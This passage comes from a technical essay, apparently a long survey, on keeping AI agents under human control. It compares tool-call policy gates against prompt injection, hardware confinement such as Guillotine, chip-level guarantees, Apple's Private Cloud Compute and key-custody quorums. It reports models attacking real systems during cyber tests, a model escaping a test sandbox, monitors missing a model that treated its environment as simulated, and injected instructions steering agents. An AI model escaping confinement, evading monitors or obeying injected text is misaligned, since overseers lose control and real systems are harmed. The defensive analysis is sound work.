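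| Omega | AMD and NVIDIA hardware, a monitor, a Linux-based platform, the orchestrator | Calls to tools and other agents obey the policy, even on a hostile cloud | Partly | 39.8 ms per policy check |
| PunkGo | Permission checker, budget ledger, request validator, log and its proof generator | Agents can't alter the record of reported actions unnoticed | Yes | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action |

The check itself takes little time. Omega's adds less than 2.5% to the time of a model request. CaMeL is slow because it repeatedly has a model write and revise programs. The timings in the table come from *ToolFence* (2026), which measured them on 200 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in material agents read. ToolFence's own design took 10.3 seconds, partly because it approves expected calls by rule and sends only unexpected ones for review. In another AgentDojo test, *AgentSys*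 (2026) found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2.60 million for Progent, another defence that works outside the model. Both comparisons come from developers of competing designs.

A more serious drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but its task completion rate collapsed. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner had written a loop with an option for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools the agent used. The loss was smaller in *Bounded Agents* (2026), where enforcement outside the model lowered the completion rate by 8.6 percentage points. That is roughly the loss Bhattarai and Vu consider acceptable, since their target for Trinity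 is under 10%.

Omega's policies reduced the success rate of attacks from about 98% to zero. Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policies, so the result shows that the orchestrator enforces rules written for attacks they had anticipated. In one of the five attack categories, the result also depended on the user refusing permission. With one model, agents completed 99% of tasks without an attack, 71.2% with a malicious instruction in their context, and 81% with both the malicious instruction and the policies. The policies raised the completion rate under attack because the orchestrator told the agent about each refusal, and the agent could try something else.

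Omega's TCB is large because it includes Linux. The prototype ran without trusted boot or the processor feature meant to keep agents out of the orchestrator's memory. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding this memory isolation would slow agents by at most 0.03%, but nobody has yet tested how well the complete design protects the system.

PunkGo is faster partly because it doesn't carry out actions or confine agents. An agent can therefore act without reporting to it. An agent that reports running a program has to include the program's exit code and a hash of its output. PunkGo can hold such a report for a person's approval, but by then the program has already run. Zhang acknowledges that the log records agents' own reports, and that anyone with full control of the operating system could rewrite it. The firm's agent has that control on every server, so PunkGo would have to run elsewhere.

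PunkGo also doesn't log refusals. Zhang argues that repeated attempts use up an agent's budget, but in the published sequence of steps PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before deducting anything from that budget. The staff would surely want to know about a hundred refused attempts to delete backups. The log also scales poorly. Proving that an entry was in a log of 10,000 took 19 milliseconds, but a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. At 5,000 actions a day, the firm's agent would pass that size in three weeks. Zhang attributes the problem to the way the program loads hashes, which should be possible to fix.

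### Rules for tasks that nobody foresaw

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that follow-up requests are particularly awkward when each task needs its own policy. By the time one arrives, the agent has usually read untrusted material, which could influence any new policy a model writes. Clearing the agent's memory first is safe but discards useful work.

Omega's designers have people write templates in advance. The agent's developer writes the rule with blanks in it, and the user fills in the values, such as which files the agent may open. This suits server operations, where most tasks recur. For unusual tasks, the firm could let a model draft a policy but apply it only within limits that the staff have signed:

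permitted actions = standing limits ∩ task policy.

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. A bad draft might then block useful work or allow something unwise, but it couldn't exceed the standing limits. PunkGo similarly lets an agent delegate only permissions it already has.

Templates can also miss a wrong action when it is of the same type as the legitimate task. In *Bounded Agents*, 14 of the remaining failures (78%) involved such an action. A rule that allows an agent to make the right update to a scheduled payment, by itself, also allows a wrong one. Stricter rules about amounts and recipients would catch some of these cases, but they take more work to write and would block more legitimate payments.

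Some rules also depend on facts that a simple program can't establish. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a deterministic gate but accept that it may need a probabilistic classifier to decide, for example, whether a document is sensitive. The classifier's answer may be wrong even if the gate applies its rule correctly.

### Actions too small or too large to judge

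A gate needs to check actions in a form that rules can usefully describe. Some agents work by moving a mouse and pressing keys, and a rule about clicks at certain screen positions would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages a browser sends to a website. However the agent clicks, a request to delete a file reaches the site as a recognisable message. The site's developers have to explain what their messages mean.

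CaMeL's method can also work for agents that operate a screen, but the planner has to prepare for everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found in tests that the defence raised the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

The firm's agent is more likely to make requests that are too large. If it requests to run a script called "cleanup", the gate checks it as one action, but the script may contain a thousand commands. Trinity therefore leaves free-form execution off the list of actions the agent can request. The agent could request "restart this service" or "compress these logs", and the executor would translate that into commands. Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that this is too restrictive by arguing that every deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that explicit limits are better than ones the model has to infer.

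That is convincing for routine work, but less so for an unfamiliar crash at night, when an engineer would try whatever seemed promising. Sharma and Shah propose running each permitted call in a sandbox with only the rights that call needs. The firm could let the agent experiment freely in a copy of the server with no passwords or network connection, then check its proposed repair before applying it to the real server. This is slower, and some faults won't appear in the copy.

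### Permitted steps, forbidden results

An agent can obey the rule "never delete a backup less than 30 days old" and still leave a firm with no backups. Suppose it switches off the nightly backup on 1 June, which it is allowed to do for routine maintenance. By 1 July every backup is more than 30 days old, and the agent may delete them all.

CaMeL's policies can miss this kind of problem because they examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it starts. Their program converts the plan into a map of possible states and uses a model checker, which searches every path through the map. The firm could require

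A[¬delete U verified],

which means that on every path, no deletion happens until someone has verified a newer backup. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the planning model can revise the plan. The map treats loops as able to run any number of times, so the checker may also reject some safe plans.

This check covers one plan, but the agent's actions in June and July would belong to different plans. A rule about the result would catch the problem by permitting a deletion only if at least seven verified backups from the past ten days will remain. The gate then needs a backup count that the agent can't falsify, so the count must come from another source.

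Other combinations of actions can leak information. Reading a password file and sending an email may each be legitimate, but the email shouldn't contain the password. CaMeL and Trinity address this by keeping labels on data as it moves between steps. Omega's call limits handle simple repetition, such as buying the same item twice.

Individually safe agents can also combine into an unsafe system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents, each protected by CaMeL, could together still send data to an attacker. One agent passed untrusted text to the other as part of its instructions, and the second agent treated that text as trusted. The paper's fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced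 the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Bhattarai and Vu concede that no method can decide in general whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They claim only to enforce rules that people have specified, and they accept that cautious rules will sometimes block legitimate work. The firm will probably discover some harmful combinations of actions only after they happen, so it also needs copies of its backups that no permitted sequence can reach.

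### A boundary that was not there

All these guarantees hold only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September and said that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

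Text in a prompt doesn't close a network connection. The models' training also didn't keep them from attacking real systems, though one stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic later tested whether monitoring by other models would have helped. Its new real-time monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

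Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every test and to keep the API keys for its models outside it. Verification wouldn't catch every fault. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

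A forgotten password would be the firm's equivalent of the open connection, because an agent that still has an administrator's login or the password of a baseboard management controller can bypass the gate. The firm has to move all such credentials to the executor, then test from the agent's position whether the agent can reach a server without a permit. It should repeat the test whenever the network changes. Moving the credentials would also remove the administrator's rights that the agent would need for many attacks on secure boot. The executor would then hold those rights for every server, so the firm should keep it off the machines that the agent runs.

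## Designs that put human control into the hardware

The firm's gate and executor are programs on ordinary computers, so they depend on firmware, operating systems and passwords that staff have to keep away from the agent. Some designers would build that separation into the hardware. Guillotine is a 2025 proposal for a computer that confines a hostile AI model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a 2025 plan to develop AI chips that can prove or limit how their owners use them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, is a working service that handles AI requests from phones and computers.

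### Guillotine: separate cores for the supervisor

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the virtual machines it controls, so they share caches and other internal circuits that can leak information about the hypervisor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that the AI model is the attacker and may study the hypervisor for weaknesses. It therefore gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wires running from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

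A hypervisor core is wired to a model core so that it can pause the model core, read and change its memory, or switch it off. The hypervisor core can also lock the model core's memory settings so that no new code can run there after start-up, which is meant to keep a model from rewriting itself.

Model cores can't operate any device directly, and the design counts GPUs as devices along with disks and network cards. Each use of a device takes four steps:

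1. The model core writes a request in a small area of memory that both sides can use.
2. It signals a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device.
4. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and signals back.

Guillotine's wiring enforces complete mediation. It also simplifies the hypervisor, which no longer has to divide one processor among several guests. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be formally verified, as seL4 was. But GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic, so the hypervisor would have to handle that work as well. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but they present only a design, without measurements.

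Administrators control the machine from a console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. Before loading a model, the console uses remote attestation to check the hardware and the hypervisor. It can then set any of six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model communicates through the hypervisor under the usual restrictions |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs further, or records more |
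| Severed | The model can't communicate, but its cores stay on so that people can examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so that people have to replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machine |

The hypervisor can move to a stricter level by itself, but only the console can relax the level, after a vote among its administrators.

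The console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. This works like the firm's hourly permit, but it cuts the power, so it doesn't rely on software that an agent might have removed.

The drawback is unwanted shutdowns. Suppose the two sides exchange one heartbeat a second, and one in a million is lost by chance. If a single loss triggered a shutdown, the machine would go offline about every 12 days. Requiring three losses in a row would almost eliminate these shutdowns, but would let the model run for two more seconds after a real failure.

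### The detector inside the trusted part

Guillotine's hypervisor passes its observations to a "black-box misbehavior detector", which decides when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues include the detector in the trusted computing base (TCB) but don't specify its design. They mention methods that examine a model's internal activity and others that filter its inputs and outputs. A good detector would probably be an AI model itself, so people couldn't verify it.

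Whether the detector undermines Guillotine's claim to a small trusted part depends on the security policy. If the policy requires only that people can always cut the model off, Guillotine could provide a small, verifiable off switch, and the detector hardly matters. Even a detector that misses everything can't relax the isolation level or stop the console from cutting the power. But if the policy requires harmful behaviour to stop before a person has noticed it, everything depends on the detector, which isn't a small, verifiable part.

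Mickens and colleagues place the detector in the hypervisor software, where it would process data from a model they assume to be hostile. A bug in the detector could then expose the verified code around it. It would be safer to run the detector on its own cores and allow it only to raise an alarm.

A bigger limitation for the firm is that Guillotine confines only the machine that runs the model, while the firm's agent works on other servers through the network. A command to delete those servers' backups would leave the Guillotine machine as an ordinary message, so the firm would still need its gate. Taking the machine offline wouldn't restore the backups or stop programs the agent had already started elsewhere.

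Mickens and colleagues try to limit such effects through law as well as hardware. They want governments to require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines, and regulators to issue each machine a certificate that identifies it to other computers as a Guillotine machine. Guillotine hypervisors would not connect to each other, which would prevent their models from working together to improve themselves.

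### Guarantees built into AI chips

A regulator can't rely on ordinary attestation if the AI developer owns the building where the hardware is kept and may have tampered with it. Rival states that want to check each other's AI development have the same problem, and they may not agree on an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government's research funding agency ARIA, proposes hardware that could take the inspector's place.

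Each AI chip, or a group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. This is a separate chip with an open design, which can see the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip. It could sign statements about what the chip had done, such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train", without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules. For example, it could:

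- block the chip outside an approved area, or when its operating licence expires
- stop a training run that exceeds a limit on computation
- encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can load them
- require safety tests during large training runs.

The same hardware could serve the chip's owner or a group of states, depending on who is allowed to set the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be badly abused.

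Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss where to put the guarantee processor. They favour a position on the chip's data path, where it can encrypt outgoing data and so control which chips work together. They estimate the cost for NVIDIA's H100, which can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, by assuming 75 operations to encrypt each byte:

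share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15).

This gives about 0.5% for the 128 GB a second that can pass between the GPU and the rest of the server, 3% for the 900 GB a second on its fast links to other GPUs, and 11% for the 3,000 GB a second it exchanges with its own memory. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for outsiders to start, partly because operators can replace it without redesigning the GPU.

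### Counting the computation behind a model

To enforce a limit on training, each guarantee processor would have to include work from other chips without counting any of it twice, because thousands of chips exchange results during a training run. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

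Petrie and Aarne instead have each chip keep a list with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. The chip sends this list with the data, and the receiving chip keeps the higher figure for each entry. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes up roughly 30 MB, small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

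A developer could still try to split one large training run into several and feed the results of each into the next as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting outside data only if an auditor has examined it, or if someone recorded its hash months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years to use 10^27 operations.

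The AI chip might also misreport its calculations, so the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. If that let it recheck one result in 192, it would usually miss a single false result, but it would catch at least one of 1,000 with probability

1 − (191/192)^1,000 ≈ 99.5%.

Sampling works well here because hiding a large training run would require many false results. It would work poorly for catching an agent that needs only one forbidden command.

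Some rules, such as a ban on a certain type of training, are harder to turn into arithmetic. For these, Petrie and Aarne consider having a language model read the records on the device. That model would become part of the TCB, as Guillotine's detector does, so a small guarantee processor can contain a large model that can't be verified.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between evidence about the past and promises about the future. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for evidence about the past, because inspectors can see that someone has opened it and stop trusting the chip's statements. But an owner who wants to break a promise might not care about leaving evidence, so promises need a tamper-responding enclosure, which disables the chip before the owner can get past the guarantee processor.

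Such an enclosure can have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps the sensors and circuit working when the power is off. When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of stored charge. Because the chip's memory is inside too, the enclosure would help prevent someone from attaching an interposer to the memory bus.

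Another option is to derive the secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure then destroys the key, even without a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, so the device might react too slowly to some attacks unless it also has active sensors.

The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, an intruder who took over the guarantee processors could destroy a whole data centre. False alarms would still be expensive. Even if each chip had one false alarm every thousand years, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 chips a year.

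Companies have long protected small cryptographic devices with protective enclosures. Petrie and Aarne found four such devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken those four, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. AI chips are harder to enclose because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure's walls.

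Repairs are another difficulty. Sealing a whole rack is simpler than sealing each chip, but if 5% of chips failed each year, a rack of 72 would have about a 97.5% chance of at least one failure within a year. The operator would need spare chips inside the rack, or a way to let technicians in without letting them tamper.

### How long the chips would take

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own estimates imply a much longer wait. They allow 1 to 4 years to build the technology into all the leading AI chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive for the most advanced AI development, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start serious work. If they started in January 2027, chips without guarantees would become uncompetitive for that development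 between late 2030 and late 2034.

That range is based on rough guesses about design times and assumes that computing power will keep growing rapidly. If growth slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer. Adding equipment to existing servers could be faster, perhaps 2 to 4 years if the equipment fitted in easily, but an owner might find it easier to disconnect.

A prototype that measured power use in fine detail existed by April 2025. Power readings can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing, and they are hard to falsify without altering the hardware. But Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the remaining parts add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, not counting integration, compared with 11 person-years for the original proof of seL4.

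Even a finished system would control only the computation on chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching for software vulnerabilities can't detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them. Similarly, the firm's GPUs do much the same arithmetic whether the agent is writing a command to restart a service or to delete the backups.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

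Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

1. **Stateless computation.** A server uses personal data only to answer the request, then deletes it. Each restart also changes the disk's encryption keys, so any data left there becomes unreadable.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical mechanisms have to uphold Apple's promises. For example, a device encrypts its request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
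3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's engineers have no remote login that could get round the protections, even during an outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** Someone who controls a few servers can't steer a chosen person's requests to them. The routing information doesn't identify the user, and another company's relay hides the device's network address.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Apple publishes the software for inspection, and devices send data only to servers whose measurements match the public log.

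The third requirement would be useful to the firm because an agent can't misuse an administrator's login on a machine that doesn't have one. The gate and the signing service change rarely, so they could run without remote logins if staff were willing to repair them in person.

Before the servers start running, Apple also photographs their components at high resolution, seals each server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. Several teams check the machines again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Each server that passes receives a certificate, and devices will not use a server without one. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process.

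In *PCC*, a review of Apple's announcement, Trail of Bits called the design excellent in conventional security terms but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. An iPhone can confirm that a server runs software Apple has approved, but the user still relies on Apple to build trustworthy chips and certify only genuine servers.

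### Moving to another company's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the most demanding tasks, including those where a model uses tools, will run there. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) says the servers combine Intel's TDX, the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which checks the start-up process.

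Customers usually choose confidential computing to keep the cloud provider's software out of the TCB. Apple instead includes everything from the firmware to the host's operating system, because it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from the host. This makes the TCB large, but outsiders can examine more of it because Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software for this design.

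For any component that could leak personal data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not defeat the checks. That holds only if each company's evidence independently identifies the same machine. The evidence did not do this in the TEE.fail attack, so one stolen Intel key was enough to misuse genuine NVIDIA evidence.

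Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, so it doesn't rely only on Google to say which machines belong. The ledger matters because Google both makes the Titan chip and guards the buildings, so the roots of trust are less independent than the number of manufacturers suggests. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

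Google runs servers for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), but Apple decides which software they can use to process its users' data. Apple devices send data only to PCC software that Apple has approved, so they would send nothing if Google substituted another program. Withholding data gives Apple control over the software, but it can't make Google keep the servers running. A firm that rents servers could similarly withhold the key to its model's weights from any server running software it hasn't approved.

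Approved software can still have faults. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in PCC's server software that could leak sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position on the network. It affected every version before 5E290.3. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, August 2026) reports a reward for Drinor Selmanaj, who found a flaw that let an attacker write files with full system rights and redirect the service's telemetry (its operating data). Publishing the software gives outsiders a better chance of finding such flaws.

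PCC is designed for privacy, and none of its five requirements restrains the model. Privacy can make a model harder to restrain. Guillotine would record a model's inputs and outputs so that people could review them, whereas PCC deletes them and has no general-purpose log. If a model in PCC proposed a harmful action, the check would have to happen on the user's device or at the service that carried out the action.

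### The three designs against the firm's conditions

The first four of the six conditions for authoritative control concern the machinery, so they apply to all three designs.

| Condition | Guillotine (proposal) | Hardware-enabled guarantees (development plan) | Private Cloud Compute (deployed service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to check | Yes for the off switch, if someone proves the hypervisor correct; no for the detector | Possible for the processor itself, but checking workloads needs much more software | No, but Apple publishes the software for inspection |
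| Starts unmodified | The console loads the hypervisor and checks the machine before loading a model | Secure boot with protection against old versions, inside a sealed enclosure | Secure boot, signed code and inspected hardware |
| Others can confirm this | Attestation and regular inspections | Signed statements, an open design and examination of sample chips | Devices compare each server with a public log |
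| No consequential action goes round it | Covers devices on the model's own machine, but not its effects on other computers | Covers computation on equipped chips, but not other chips or the use of the results | Covers access to personal data, but not what the model proposes |

The fourth condition is the hardest for all three designs to meet because the damage can happen on a machine that the design doesn't cover. The firm's gate covers actions on its servers, so better hardware would support the gate rather than replace it.

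The firm can use some of these ideas without new chips. It could power the agent's computer through a switch with a timer, which staff renew from a console on a separate cable. If the renewals stopped, the computer would lose power whatever the agent's software did. The firm's servers would keep running, but crashed services would stay down until an engineer took over. The switch would also have to control every machine that can run the agent, since the agent could otherwise copy itself to another server and keep running there.

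## Who holds the keys and what they see when they approve

Guillotine's administrators vote before they relax a model's isolation, and the firm's managers sign before the agent gets wider permissions. In both cases, human control depends on three things: who holds the key, who has the right to use it, and whether that person understands what they are authorising. A courier carrying a smart card in a sealed bag holds a key but has no right to use it. An intruder who gets into a signing server can sign without ever holding the key. A manager whose screen shows false information may hold the key legitimately and still not know what the signature will do.

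If one manager holds the firm's key, an attacker can misuse it with one bribe or one stolen password. Requiring a quorum, the minimum number of key holders who must approve an action, reduces that risk.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented quorum protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so a resolver (a server that looks up names) can detect a forged answer. The chain of signatures ends at one root key. Resolvers worldwide store the public half of this key and accept it without further checks.

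ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign internally so that the key is never exposed to ordinary computers. IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, sets the rules for using them in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). A module works only when three of seven "crypto officers" supply their credentials. The officers must be independent of ICANN and of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Every credential has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy. Publishing it does little harm, because the protection comes from safes, locked rooms and witnesses. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer takes home only the key to a safe deposit box. The smart card stays in the box, so a bribed officer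 can't sign anything from home.

Signing ceremonies usually take place four times a year. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the main steps:

1. Staff take a module and a laptop out of the safes and start the laptop from a DVD that nobody can rewrite.
2. The officers' cards activate the module.
3. The laptop loads Verisign's signing request and displays its hash as 32 ordinary words.
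4. A Verisign representative, whose identity staff have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy. Everyone else compares them with the screen.
5. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

Few people can compare 64 hexadecimal digits by ear, but a room full of people will notice a wrong word. The comparison shows that the request is the one Verisign sent, but not that its contents are sensible. A tampered laptop could also display the right words and sign something else, so the read-only disc matters, and Verisign checks the result before using it. The policy also limits the damage from a bad signature by allowing the root key to sign only one kind of record and limiting each signature's validity to 21 days.

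The backups use a different kind of quorum. ICANN encrypts them under a second key and splits that key into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. A toy version for two holders uses a straight line and keeps only remainders after dividing by 11. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the first holder gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, and the second gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 after taking the remainder. Together they can work out the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which has remainder 3, and then the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Either share alone fits every possible secret equally well. A scheme that needs five shares works the same way, with a curve that takes five points to determine.

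Such wide custody makes changes slow. ICANN replaced the root key in October 2026 for only the second time since 2010. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates the new key's creation to April 2024. ICANN blames the long wait on the pandemic, which forced people to attend ceremonies remotely, and on a change of hardware modules. It published the new key in January 2025 so that resolvers could learn it, because a resolver that checks signatures but hasn't learned the new key would reject genuine answers after the switch. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had learned it by then. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS, says the change took place as planned on 11 October, although ICANN had received reports of problems on some systems and was assessing them. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

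The firm could hold a small ceremony like this when it replaces the agent's model, but it couldn't assemble three independent witnesses for every Friday-night request about backups.

### Keys that the wrong people used

A hardware module keeps a key from leaving, but it may still sign whatever a connected computer sends. This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. Fox-IT, a security company investigating for the Dutch government, found that an intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar kept its keys in modules inside a physically secure room, but the intruder reached the certificate servers over the network and obtained administrator rights. An employee had to activate a key with a smart card, but once the key was active, the intruder could use it without removing it from the module.

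Somebody then used a false Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. It missed the Google certificate, which was discovered at the end of August when an Iranian user saw a browser warning. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

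The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report describes how a group linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use tokens signed with that key to get into organisations' email accounts too. In May and June 2023 the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage. The State Department noticed the intrusion first. The Board judged the intrusion preventable. Microsoft couldn't tell the Board how the group had got the key.

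In both cases the signatures were mathematically valid, so the firm's servers need other grounds for refusing an order. They should reject expired orders and any key past its retirement date. Staff also need a record of every signature, kept on a machine that the agent can't alter, and someone has to compare that record with the orders that managers remember approving.

### Five of seven to loosen, three of seven to tighten

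Mickens and colleagues give Guillotine's console seven administrators. At least five must agree to relax a model's isolation, but three can tighten it. A hardware security module enforces the five-vote rule. Suppose an attacker has compromised each administrator with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of the seven are compromised is

P(k or more) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7−i), for i from k to 7,

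where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. For k = 5, the sum is

21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.018%.

For k = 3, the probability is about 2.6%, so an attacker is about 145 times as likely to be able to force a needless shutdown as to release the model. Three compromised administrators could also keep the machine shut down, because the other four can't reach the five votes needed to restart it.

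The same numbers apply to absences. If each administrator is unreachable a tenth of the time, the group will be unable to relax the isolation 2.6% of the time and unable to tighten it 0.018% of the time. This bias toward isolation is sensible for a dangerous model, but a hospital that depends on the model might prefer a different balance.

All of this assumes that the administrators fail separately. Mickens and colleagues chose the rule partly to withstand a model that has deceived some of them, but all seven may rely on the same console to tell them what they are voting on. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls what it displays, and that honest administrators approve a convincing request. The chance of a wrongful release becomes

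0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00018 ≈ 1.02%,

nearly 60 times the original figure. Requiring all seven votes would reduce it only to about 1%, because the attacker doesn't need to corrupt anyone. Seven honest people will all approve the same false description.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and at least three people had to sign each transaction. The signers all prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page supplied by another company, Safe, and the thieves exploited that shared page. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

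CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* traces the attack to a Safe developer's compromised computer. The attackers changed the web page's code so that it displayed one transaction and sent another to the signers' hardware devices. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said every signer had seen the correct address. The security company Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems at that stage, according to a forensic report seen by DL News. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

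The rightful signers supplied three valid signatures, and the attackers didn't steal a key or break a signature scheme. Requiring thirty signers would probably not have helped if they had all used the same page.

The signers could also have checked their hardware devices, each of which received the real transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without checking the full details on the devices. That was careless, but such devices often show a complex transaction as raw data or a hash, which few people can interpret.

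### A screen that other software cannot change

A trusted path protects against false screens. It is a channel between a person and the trusted component that no other software can imitate or alter. The Orange Book required one for logging in to systems of class B2 and above, so that a program couldn't collect passwords by displaying a fake login screen. Windows has used Ctrl+Alt+Delete for this purpose because ordinary programs can't intercept it.

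The firm's managers send their instructions from laptops. Remote attestation can let a laptop confirm that it has reached the genuine signing machine, but it doesn't show the manager that the laptop hasn't been compromised. If the agent also maintains the staff's laptops, it could show a manager "compress logs on server 12" while submitting a request to delete backups. The firm could instead connect a small screen and two buttons directly to the signing machine. The signing program would generate the on-screen text from the same bytes it is about to sign, and managers could approve them only with the buttons.

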